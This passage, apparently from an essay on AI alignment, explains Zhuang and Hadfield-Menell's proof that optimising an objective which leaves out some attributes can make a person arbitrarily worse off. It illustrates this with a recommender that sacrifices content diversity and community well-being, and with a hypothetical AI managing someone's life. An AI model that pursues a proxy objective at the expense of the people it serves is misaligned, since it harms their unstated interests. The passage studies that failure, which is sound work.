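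Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why, using a model in which all the attributes compete for limited resources, so improving one eventually takes something from the others. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed objective that leaves out an attribute makes the person arbitrarily badly off if the missing attribute can fall far enough. In their example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, then falls below where it started as the system sacrifices content diversity and community well-being. An AI that managed much of Tom's life would face the same competition for his time and energy, so it would affect even things Ruth had never thought to mention.
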